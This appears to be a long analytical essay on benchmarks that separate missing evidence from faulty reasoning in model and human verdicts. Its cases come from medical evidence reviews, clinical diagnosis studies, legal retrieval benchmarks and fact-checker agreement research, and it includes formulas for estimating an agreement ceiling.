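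Another question is whether drains after surgery affect the formation of lymphocysts, which are pockets of fluid. One study found effects in both directions and the other found no significant difference. The reviewers pooled the data and concluded there was no difference, while DeepSeek V3 described the conflict without trying to combine the results and answered "uncertain effect". But the version of one article that the model received didn't give the number of cases under both treatments, so even a good statistician might not have been able to repeat the reviewers' calculation from the packet.

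The team also tried a prompt that told models to summarise each study's design and population, grade its evidence, and then answer from the summaries. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. The summaries may have left out figures the model needed, so the drop doesn't prove that advice on grading evidence is useless.

MedEvidence tests models only with the gold evidence supplied. The best model still disagrees with the reviewers about 38% of the time, but this result can't show how much the studies helped or how many conclusions the models already knew. The packets also leave out the reviewers' discussions and their shared sense of how much doubt makes an effect "uncertain". A useful extra run would add the reviewers' ratings of bias in each study but not their conclusion. If the models then answered "uncertain effect" where the reviewers did, they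 had been missing the appraisal of the studies. If they still didn't, they probably had a different threshold for uncertainty.

**With and without the conclusion.** *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), an older dataset, shows how much easier the task becomes when the packet contains the conclusion. It contains medical articles whose titles are questions, such as whether taking statins before heart surgery reduces atrial fibrillation afterwards. Two annotators answered yes, no or maybe, one after reading the abstract's conclusion and the other after reading only the rest of the abstract. They discussed any disagreements to settle the final label.

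| | Conclusion shown | Conclusion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 90.4% | 78.0% |
| BioBERT (an early biomedical language model) | 80.8% | 66.9% |

Seeing the conclusion raised the human's score by 12 points and the model's by 14. The paper's best training method, which also used the conclusions, raised BioBERT's score with the conclusion hidden to 68.1%. Hiding the conclusion doesn't remove all of the authors' interpretation, because about three quarters of a sample of abstracts also put the results into words, such as "significantly lower". *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses a newer variant that removes the whole abstract and makes the model search for evidence. That search could return the same article with its conclusion, so this variant needs the same leakage controls as fact-checking.

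### Diagnosis from a full record or from requested tests

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston hospital with acute abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The model had to give the main diagnosis recorded in the discharge summary.

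In the full-record condition, the model received the patient's history, physical examination, relevant laboratory results and abdominal scan reports. In the other condition, it received only the history and had to request everything else step by step until it was ready to diagnose.

| Model | Full record | Requested information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 13.3 points |
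| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 points |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 11.2 points |

All three are versions of Llama 2, which is now several generations old. The hospital's data agreement ruled out models that run on an outside company's servers, such as GPT-4.

A retrieval ablation would classify these 11 to 13 points as an information gap, even though the missing results were available and the models hadn't requested them. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, and it diagnosed 44.1% of those patients correctly. WizardLM requested a physical examination in fewer than two thirds of all cases, although the guidelines for all four diseases call for one. Knowing which test to order is a large part of diagnostic reasoning. Some of the difference may also come from the length of the exchange, because the models often broke the required format and sometimes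 had to summarise earlier results to stay within their input limit.

Four hospital physicians diagnosed 80 of the patients from the same full-record packets the models received. The three German residents averaged 87.5% correct, and the more experienced American physician got 92.5%. The five models in this comparison, including two trained on medical texts, averaged 16 to 25 points lower than the physicians. It is reasonable to call this difference a reasoning gap, because the physicians could usually reach the recorded diagnosis from the packet alone. They still missed about 11% of the diagnoses. Some of those misses were probably mistakes, but in other cases the hospital team may have known something the packet didn't include.

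The models were often less accurate when given more evidence. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis was 18.5% higher with only the history and radiology reports than with the full record, and its accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6% higher with only the history and laboratory results. A physician can't use this to help the model, because choosing the best single test requires already suspecting the right disease. The models also had trouble interpreting test results. WizardLM recognised only 24.1% of high laboratory values as high when given each value with its normal range.

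Hager and colleagues kept only the "findings" section of each radiology report, since later sections often state the diagnosis. They also removed patients whose history named the disease and blanked out any remaining mentions of the main diagnosis. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, which tested models on similar hospital notes, warns that details can make a diagnosis obvious even after this kind of cleaning.

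The findings are also a radiologist's reading of the images. About 83% of the reports on patients with appendicitis describe the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid, which leaves a reader little to work out. The packet records how ill a patient looked or how the abdomen felt to the examining doctor only where somebody wrote it down. It also includes only the first result of each laboratory test, so it doesn't show whether a value was getting worse.

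### Crossing the interview with the diagnostician

Hager and colleagues' two conditions show how much worse a model does when it has to gather information itself, but not whether a physician would have gathered better information. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) uses a design that can separate these questions. AMIE, a Google system for diagnostic conversations, and primary care physicians used text chat to interview actors playing patients. Each case went to both AMIE and a physician, in random order, and both then listed possible diagnoses.

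AMIE's lists were more accurate, which could mean that it asked better questions or made better use of the answers. To find out which, the study also has AMIE diagnose from the physicians' interviews.

Suppose AMIE is right on 80% of cases from its own interviews and the physicians are right on 65% from theirs. (These figures are invented.) If AMIE also scores 80% from the physicians' interviews, the physicians had obtained the necessary information, and AMIE's 15-point advantage comes from interpretation. If it scores only 65%, it does no better than the physicians with the same material, so its advantage comes from the questions it asks. A score in between would mean both matter.

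A single gold condition can't separate missing information from faulty reasoning. Somebody has to decide what goes into the gold packet, usually with the answer in mind. In the hospital study, the choice of laboratory results came from the guidelines for the four target diseases. A predictor that does well with such a packet may still be unable to work out what to ask. Interview transcripts contain the gaps and irrelevant answers that each interviewer produced. Comparing two readers of the same transcript isolates interpretation, and the effect of information gathering can be isolated by giving one reader transcripts from two interviewers. Neither comparison requires a complete record of the evidence.

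In the fourth combination, physicians would diagnose from AMIE's interviews. As with the two-by-two comparison of models and evidence, the value of better questions may depend on who reads the answers. The hospital study is missing a similar combination, because no physician diagnosed from tests a model had ordered.

Interviews can also reveal the verdict, because physicians often tell patients what they suspect. An experimenter should cut those remarks before giving the transcript to another reader. The interviews may also have contained less information than in-person ones would have, because the physicians weren't used to consulting by text chat.

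When actors play patients, the experimenter knows the intended diagnosis from the start, but a real diagnosis can depend on facts that emerge later. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE in a primary care clinic, where it interviewed patients before they saw their doctor. Some final diagnoses followed further tests and appointments, so AMIE could not have had the same information. Others were the doctor's presumptive diagnosis, unconfirmed by a test or specialist. When AMIE missed the final diagnosis, it may therefore have lacked a later result, or the doctor may have been wrong. For this reason, the team analysed different types of final diagnosis separately.

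In cancer treatment, the verdict is a panel's recommendation. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review of AI systems that support these panels, describes a comparison between ChatGPT-4o and a hospital team on 138 cases of soft-tissue sarcoma. Experts rated the agreement as substantial, but the model sometimes chose different chemotherapy or put the treatments in a different order. The review attributes the model's limitations to the fact that language models generate text without real clinical reasoning.

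The team's discussion is another possible cause. A surgeon might know that a tumour will be difficult to remove, or a patient might prefer a smaller chance of cure to severe side effects. Adding the patient's preferences to the case file would supply missing information. But if the panel and the model had the same file and weighed survival against side effects differently, more documents wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

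### Judgments written after the decision

A published court judgment contains the outcome as well as the facts and the law, so a retrieval ablation that supplies its text can give the model the verdict it is supposed to predict. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right*, reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) explains that many of those papers used text from the final judgment, including the verdict, as input. Their scores show that a model can find an outcome in a document, which doesn't help a lawyer whose case is still undecided.

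Deleting the verdict from a judgment doesn't solve the problem, because judges write up the facts after they have decided. Suppose an employee says she was dismissed without warning, and her employer says it warned her twice. The documents from before the hearing contain both accounts. If the judgment states as fact that she received no warning, the judge has already decided whom to believe. The judge may also have left out facts that no longer mattered. A model that reads the judgment without its verdict only has to apply the law to facts the judge has established.

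As with other leaks, the reasoning gap would look too small and the information gap too large, because much of the apparent information gap would come from the judge's reasoning about the evidence.

Using only documents that existed before the decision avoids this. Medvedeva and colleagues took this approach in 2021 by forecasting judgments for applications still pending at the European Court of Human Rights. In a trial, however, these documents would still lack the testimony given at the hearing and the judge's impression of the witnesses. When several judges decide a case, their private discussion is also missing. An experimenter could add a transcript of the hearing and see how much of the disagreement remains.

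Citations are also a poor substitute for gold evidence. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, criticise datasets that pair the facts of Indian Supreme Court cases with the earlier cases that the lawyers cited. Their example is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposed snail in it. Courts around the world cite the case for points of law in disputes with unrelated facts. A list of citations doesn't show which passage the court relied on or for what purpose.

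### Legal questions with the relevant passage

Few legal datasets pair a question with both an answer and the supporting passage. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) notes that early legal benchmarks didn't test retrieval and later ones cover only parts of the problem. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, provide two datasets that allow all three conditions. One has multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam, each with a short invented dispute. The other has yes-or-no questions about state housing law, which legal researchers answered by searching the statutes. The housing answers are closer to slow verdicts, although both kinds of question have a fixed answer.

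| Questions | Model | No passage | Retrieved passage | Gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 37.8% | 45.0% | 57.4% |
| Bar exam | Llama 3, 70 billion | 52.2% | – | 68.8% |
| Bar exam | GPT-4o mini | 49.7% | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Housing law | Llama 3, 8 billion | 58.8% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Housing law | GPT-4o mini | 48.2% | 71.7% | 78.0% |

(The retrieved-passage figures for Llama are the best of many search methods, so they are slightly flattering.)

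Retrieval raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the bar exam by half a point, and supplying the gold passage added another 12.5. On housing law, retrieval added 23.5 points and the gold statutes another 6.3. The same search method ranked the gold passage in the top ten for only 14% of bar exam questions, but ranked at least one gold statute there for 69% of housing questions. Bar exam questions describe disputes in everyday words, while the relevant passages state general rules, so the two share little vocabulary.

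The gold passage added 19.5 points for the small Llama model and 16.6 for the large one, so the gain from evidence depended only slightly on model size. The small model with the gold passage also did better than the large one without it. Even with the gold passage, the large model missed 31% of the questions, and a better search couldn't have fixed those errors.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 identify the legal issue in each question and suggest rules that might apply, then added this text to the search query. With one search model, this raised the share of bar exam questions with the gold passage in the top ten results from 7.0% to 15.9%. Some of what looked like missing information was therefore a failure to recognise the relevant area of law.

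In one question, a woman sues a newspaper for invasion of privacy after it published true statements about rumours surrounding her birth. GPT-3.5 correctly identified the issue as public disclosure of private facts, which is useful for a search. It also suggested that truth might be a defence, but the gold passage says that it isn't.

The team also gave the other models GPT-3.5's text in place of a passage. This lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the bar exam from 49.7% to 47.9%, but raised it on housing law from 48.2% to 68.5%, nearly as high as with real statutes. Apparently, the models could recall or work out much of the relevant housing law without a document. The no-passage score is therefore lower than what they could achieve from memory, and most of the 23.5-point gain from retrieval may not come from information that only a search could provide.

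For 1,815 of the 3,010 bar exam questions, the gold passage is a commercial answer key's explanation of why the answer is correct, which could give the answer away. For the other 1,195, a law student looked for a supporting passage, but those questions appear in a widely used training set, so models may remember the answers. Reporting results for the three conditions separately for each group would show whether either problem matters much.

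### Dividing legal errors between search and reasoning

For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each based on one passage from a reference manual for judges. They tested every combination of three search models and two language models. Each search model had to find the right passage among 4,876.

| Search model | Right passage found | Correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct answers, GPT-5.2 |
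|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% |

Each failure goes into the first category that fits:

- *Hallucination*: the retrieved passages don't support the answer, even if it is correct.
- *Retrieval error*: the passages support the answer, but it is wrong and the search missed the right passage.
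- *Reasoning error*: the passages support the answer, but it is wrong although the search found the right passage.

Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval affects performance most. Changing the search model changed the share of correct answers by up to 20 points, while changing the language model changed it by one or two points, which could be chance. They found no sign that the gain in correct answers from a better search model depended on the language model.

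This conclusion applies to the components they tested. The search models differed greatly, with the best finding the right passage for 33 more questions than the next best. Both language models were among the strongest available in early 2026. If they had included a small language model from 2023, the choice of language model would probably have mattered much more. The questions also favour retrieval, because each is answerable from a single passage. On the bar exam questions, where the model has to apply a rule to a dispute, models with the right passage still made many mistakes. Those models were older and weaker, though, so the type of question may explain only part of the contrast.

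The categories don't establish causes, either. With Text Embedding 3 Large, the search found the right passage for 52 questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 correctly, so it answered at least 25 without that passage, using other passages or its own knowledge. As with the missing AVeriTeC pages, a failed search doesn't prove that the missing passage caused the error. Every question has one annotated passage, so a gold-evidence run would be an easy way to check.

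Because the categories are applied in order, an unsupported answer counts as a hallucination even if the search missed the passage, so poor search contributed to more failures than the retrieval category shows. GPT-5.2 gave unsupported answers to 3% of questions with Kanon 2 Embedder but to 18% with Gemini Embedding 001. It seems to fall back on its own knowledge, or invent something, when the passages don't help. Butler and Butler treat unsupported answers as failures even when they are correct, because a lawyer can't verify them. That is sensible for legal advice, but someone predicting a verdict would count them as correct.

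Butler and Butler disclose that they founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 Embedder and sponsored the benchmark. They used GPT-5.2 to grade the answers, including its own, but their internal review found the grading 99% accurate. They have published the code and data, so others can repeat the comparison.

A manual can settle what a judge should tell a jury about self-defence, but to predict whether the jury will find that a particular defendant acted reasonably, a model would also need the testimony. Even a full transcript wouldn't include how the jurors judged the witnesses or what they said to one another in the jury room. Two juries could hear the same evidence and still disagree about how much force a frightened person may use.

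## How people judge when given the same or different evidence

Experimenters can test people under much the same conditions as a model by having them judge a claim without looking anything up, after their own search, or with evidence somebody else collected. Comparing the results shows how much human disagreement comes from reading different evidence. Estimating the agreement ceiling also requires several human verdicts on each claim.

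### Judging news with and without research

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, asked American crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) to rate how misleading 368 news articles were, on a scale from 1 to 7. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three conditions:

- *No research*: workers opened the article and rated it.
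- *Own search*: workers also had to search for evidence and submit a link to the best they found.
- *Shared links*: workers read up to four links that the searchers had submitted, including the most popular ones among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

Everyone in the shared-links condition had the same material, but nobody checked whether it was sufficient, so it isn't gold evidence. The team sought 54 ratings for each article in each condition, split equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists also researched and rated the articles.

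| | No research | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among workers | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between one worker and one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

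"Agreement among workers" is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between articles. The last two rows give how many workers' ratings must be averaged to predict another journalist's ratings as well as one journalist does, or as well as the average of three journalists does.

Workers' judgments moved closer to the journalists' and to one another's whether they searched for evidence separately or read shared links. Workers who read shared links agreed with each other most, but groups of workers who had searched separately better predicted what a journalist would say. Resnick and colleagues suggest that workers who read the same links made the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

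Some of the benefit of searching may come from selection. Only 28% of the workers assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned no research, so the searchers who remained may have been more diligent. But 39% passed in the shared-links condition, and individual workers there predicted a journalist's judgment just as well as individual searchers did. Selection therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

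### Searches that increased belief in false news

Searching can also mislead people. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments on popular news articles. Participants and a panel of professional fact-checkers rated each article "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine". The fact-checkers' most common answer became the article's label. The table gives the effect of searching in percentage points.

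| Study | Design | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3 | Study 2 repeated with new people, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
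| 5 | Separate groups, with a browser extension recording the search | +10.7 | +15 |

The effects on false articles are small by the usual standards (0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations) but consistent. The number of ratings behind them ranges from 772 in Study 4 to 2,275 in Study 1.

In Study 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading switched to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true switched to "false or misleading". Claude Opus 4.8 also lost accuracy when it read retrieved passages about AVeriTeC claims, so retrieved evidence can mislead people as well as language models.

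The browser extension in Study 5 recorded what Google returned. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for a true article. Searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77% of the time (versus 21% for other searches). One headline warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable outlets are unlikely to use. Among searches that included "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, and none of the others did.

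Belief in false articles rose only among people who got lower-quality search results. This doesn't prove that the results caused the rise, because Aslett and colleagues didn't assign the results at random. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline as a search query, and they may also be easier to persuade.

### Why both results can hold

Aslett and colleagues' main result concerns only false articles, while Resnick and colleagues correlated ratings across true and false articles together. If searching makes people believe every article a little more, it raises belief in false news without lowering the correlation with journalists' ratings.

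The effect on overall accuracy then depends on the mix of true and false articles. Here, "true" counts as the right answer for a true article, and any other answer counts as right for a false one. When the effects are weighted by the number of ratings, searching raised accuracy by nearly four points in Study 1 and nearly seven in Study 5, and left it about the same in Study 2. True articles received roughly two thirds to three quarters of the ratings in these studies. If most articles had been false, as most claims PolitiFact checks are, searching would have lowered accuracy in all three.

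In the crowd-worker experiment, more articles also got a 7, the most misleading score, from nearly everyone when the workers did research, so research must have helped expose some of them. Timing could be one reason, since those workers rated articles weeks or months after publication, when more corrections were available, although Study 3 found the usual harm after a similar delay. The crowd workers had also passed a quiz, and they had to submit evidence, which might have made them search more carefully. To find out, an experiment would have to vary these conditions on the same articles.

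Topic alone doesn't determine whether searching online raises or lowers belief in misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 viewers rated the content of misleading videos less credible after an internet search, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Study 4 also concerned COVID-19, but in that study searching increased belief in false articles.

### What a search session adds to a rating

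Researchers can also use crowd workers' judgments to predict an expert's verdict. Soprano (2023) analyzed thousands of truthfulness judgments in the doctoral thesis *In Crowd Veritas* and found that non-experts often agree with experts and that their judgments improve with experience. The thesis also examines the workers' queries, the time they took, the web pages they cited and their written justifications.

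In a search session, a worker finds pages that could supply information a predictor lacks, then gives a rating that reflects how they interpreted those pages. An experimenter could give the predictor only the pages, only the ratings, or both. If the predictor did as well with the pages alone as with both, the workers would have helped mainly by finding evidence. If adding the ratings improved its predictions, the workers' interpretation was probably useful too.

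The query may also indicate how much weight to give a rating. Given Study 5's results, a predictor might reasonably give less weight to a worker who pasted the headline into the search than to one who searched for the underlying fact.

### How often professional fact-checkers agree

For *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used a program to match claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking organisation, had rated between 2016 and August 2022. They found 749 matches among Snopes's 11,639 claims. When they counted False and Pants on Fire as the same rating, 521 of the matches (69.6%) had the same rating. They read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

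| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has ratings that PolitiFact lacks, such as Miscaptioned | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed on the key fact | 57 |
| One article came out earlier, and Snopes rated the claim Unproven while PolitiFact rated it False | 13 |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 |

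Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree very well, with only one real conflict. That is reassuring for readers who worry about contradictory advice, but someone predicting exact ratings needs the agreement rate. Without the 57 pairs that weren't really the same claim, the organisations agree on 521 of 692 pairs, or 75%. Leaving out the 98 pairs with incompatible scales as well raises the rate to 88%.

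Agreement also depends on the claim. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2018 study by Chloe Lim found that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on statements in between. Her sample was small, with 1,178 PolitiFact articles, 325 from the *Post*, and 77 overlapping claims (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023, Appendix C).

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two organisations' ratings of Donald Trump's statements as president. It found moderate agreement on how deceptive a statement was and almost complete agreement on whether it was false or misleading. But the *Post*'s list contained only statements it considered false or misleading, and the main comparison used only those that PolitiFact had rated Half True or lower. That comparison therefore had little chance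 of showing a disagreement over whether a statement was true. The researchers also searched the *Post*'s list for 64 other statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True.

Aslett and colleagues' fact-checkers all judged the same recent articles, so their verdicts could be compared without matching claims afterwards. Their agreement was only 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. About two thirds of the articles in Study 1 were true, a quarter false or misleading, and a tenth undetermined. With those proportions, this kappa means that two fact-checkers gave the same answer roughly 70% of the time.

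This figure may be lower than the 88% for Snopes and PolitiFact because the fact-checkers worked quickly on articles they hadn't chosen. Organisations can also take their time and read each other's work.

### Different evidence, different standards and chance

People who reach different verdicts on a claim may have seen different evidence. On 9 April 2021 Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated it False three days later, possibly because more was known by then.

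Fact-checkers may also apply different standards to the same facts. Snopes gave a rating of False to a claim that Congress had voted itself a 21% pay rise. PolitiFact agreed that salaries hadn't changed but rated the claim Mostly False because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had increased. The one direct contradiction between them concerned a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose his citizenship. Snopes took this to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact argued that it could include any American. Standards can also change within an organisation. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute's website, notes that editors' judgment may gradually shift.

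The rest is chance, such as which editor was on duty or which argument came up first. Lee and colleagues' table has no row for chance because they looked for a reason behind every difference. Some of the 59 differences in focus might have disappeared if the same editors had judged the claims again.

An experimenter can use repeated judgments to estimate how much disagreement each of the three causes produces. Suppose two teams agree on 80% of claims when they research separately and on 86% when they receive the same packet, and each team agrees with its own earlier verdict on 92% of claims when it judges the same packet again months later. Of the 20 points of disagreement, about six come from different evidence, six from different standards and eight from chance. If the teams remember their earlier verdicts, the estimate for chance will be too low.

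The direction of the disagreements also helps explain them. If they were random, each team would be harsher about half the time. If one team is harsher in 24 of 30 disagreements, it probably has a stricter standard.

In the crowd-worker experiment, differences between workers rating the same article accounted for about 54% of the variation in ratings when workers searched separately and 49% when they all got the same links. By this rough estimate, sharing links removed only about a tenth of the disagreement, and the confidence intervals overlap. Some workers may have skimmed the links, and professionals could differ from crowd workers, but most of the disagreement in this experiment didn't come from finding different pages.

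### Estimating the agreement ceiling

The agreement ceiling is usually higher than the rate at which two deliberators agree, because a predictor can always give the verdict that most deliberators would reach.

Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each deliberator departs from the typical one independently at the same rate *e*. Two deliberators agree if both give the typical verdict or both depart from it, so their agreement rate is

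*A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

Solving for *e* gives the ceiling:

*e* = (1 − √(2*A* − 1)) / 2 and *C* = 1 − *e*

If two fact-checking teams agree on 88% of claims, *e* is about 6.4% and the ceiling is about 94%. The earlier example with 200 claims used the two teams' agreement rate of 94% as the ceiling, which the formula would raise to 97%. Variation among deliberators would then account for three points instead of six, and the remaining disagreement below the ceiling would be 19 points instead of 16. Using the raw agreement rate as the ceiling therefore makes the predictor look better than it is.

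A similar formula applies to ratings on a scale. If two journalists' ratings have a correlation of *r*, and their departures are independent and equally large, the highest expected correlation between a predictor and one of the journalists is √*r*. Resnick and colleagues' journalists had an average correlation of 0.65, so the ceiling is about 0.81. The same assumptions imply a correlation of 0.72 between the average of two journalists and another journalist, and 0.74 for the average of three. The actual figures were 0.70 and 0.73, so the assumptions fit reasonably well. The average of 18 workers who had searched had a correlation of 0.74 with a journalist, which is better than a single journalist but below the ceiling.

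The ceiling also depends on whose verdict the predictor is scored against. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend scoring a classifier against individual human raters and averaging the results, rather than against a majority vote. A majority vote is more predictable than one person's verdict. If three independent deliberators each depart from the typical verdict 6.4% of the time, their majority departs from it only about 1.2% of the time, so the ceiling for predicting the majority is nearly 99%.

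### When the estimate is wrong

**Some claims are harder than others.** If 76% of claims are obvious to everyone and verdicts on the other 24% are coin tosses, two deliberators agree 88% of the time. No predictor can do better than chance on the coin tosses, so the ceiling on accuracy is also 88%. If departures are independent and equally frequent for both deliberators, an agreement rate of 88% implies a ceiling between 88% and 94%. Lim's results suggest that difficulty varies, so the true ceiling is probably below 94%. Having several deliberators judge each claim would narrow the range.

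**Some deliberators are more consistent than others.** If one team always gives the typical verdict and another departs from it 12% of the time, they agree on 88% of claims, but the ceiling is 100% for the first team and 88% for the second. A third team makes it possible to tell them apart. Writing *A*₁₂ for the agreement rate between teams 1 and 2, and so on,

(1 − 2*e*₁)² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1)

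With agreement rates of 88%, 84% and 90%, the first team's departure rate is about 10%, so a model can predict that team's verdicts correctly at most about 90% of the time.

**Deliberators share errors.** This is the most serious problem, because agreement can then come from a common mistake or from copying. PolitiFact cited Snopes's article when it rated the DMX claim, so the two ratings weren't independent. If a second team copied the first team's verdict on a quarter of the claims, 88% agreement overall would mean 84% agreement on the rest, and the ceiling would be 91% instead of 94%.

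If all deliberators share an error, the ceiling for agreement can stay high even though the verdicts are wrong. Resnick and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of the truth, an offset shared by the rater's whole group, and the rater's own noise. Averaging removes the noise but leaves the offset. In the own-search condition, the average ratings of two random groups of 18 workers correlated at 0.94, but those of a liberal and a conservative group correlated at only 0.88. At least one political group must therefore have had an offset, but we can't tell from the ratings which one, or whether the journalists had one too.

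### When the predictor is right and the verdict is wrong

Suppose the ceiling is 94% and a predictor with gold evidence agrees with the verdict on 156 of 200 claims, or 78%. If the predictor and the deliberators depart from the typical verdict independently, the predictor gives the typical verdict on about 82% of claims. In about 10 or 11 of its 44 apparent misses, the predictor gave the typical verdict and the deliberators didn't. In the other 33 or so, the predictor departed from the typical verdict. Even these aren't all faulty reasoning, since the packet may have been insufficient or the predictor may have applied a stricter standard of proof.

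The typical verdict can also be false. Suppose all fact-checkers rely on the same faulty table for 5% of claims and otherwise depart from the typical verdict 6.4% of the time. A predictor that always knew the truth would agree with a given fact-checker on about 89% of claims, while a predictor that reproduced the shared mistake would agree on 94%. An experimenter who assumed the verdicts were correct would blame the first predictor's lower agreement on its reasoning.

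A label may also depend on a single vote. Aslett and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the false articles that would have kept their label if one fact-checker had changed their vote. The effects kept the same direction, but in two of the four studies with true-or-false ratings they were no longer statistically significant. Some loss of precision is expected with fewer articles, so this doesn't show that the original labels were wrong.

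An experimenter can check whether the human verdict was at fault in a miss by giving the disputed claim to new deliberators who haven't seen the verdict or the prediction. The new deliberators should also judge some claims on which the predictor and the original verdict agreed, since both can be wrong in the same way. If they reach the predictor's conclusion from the original packet, the first verdict was probably unusual. If they reach it only after finding new documents, the first verdict may have been reasonable when it was given.
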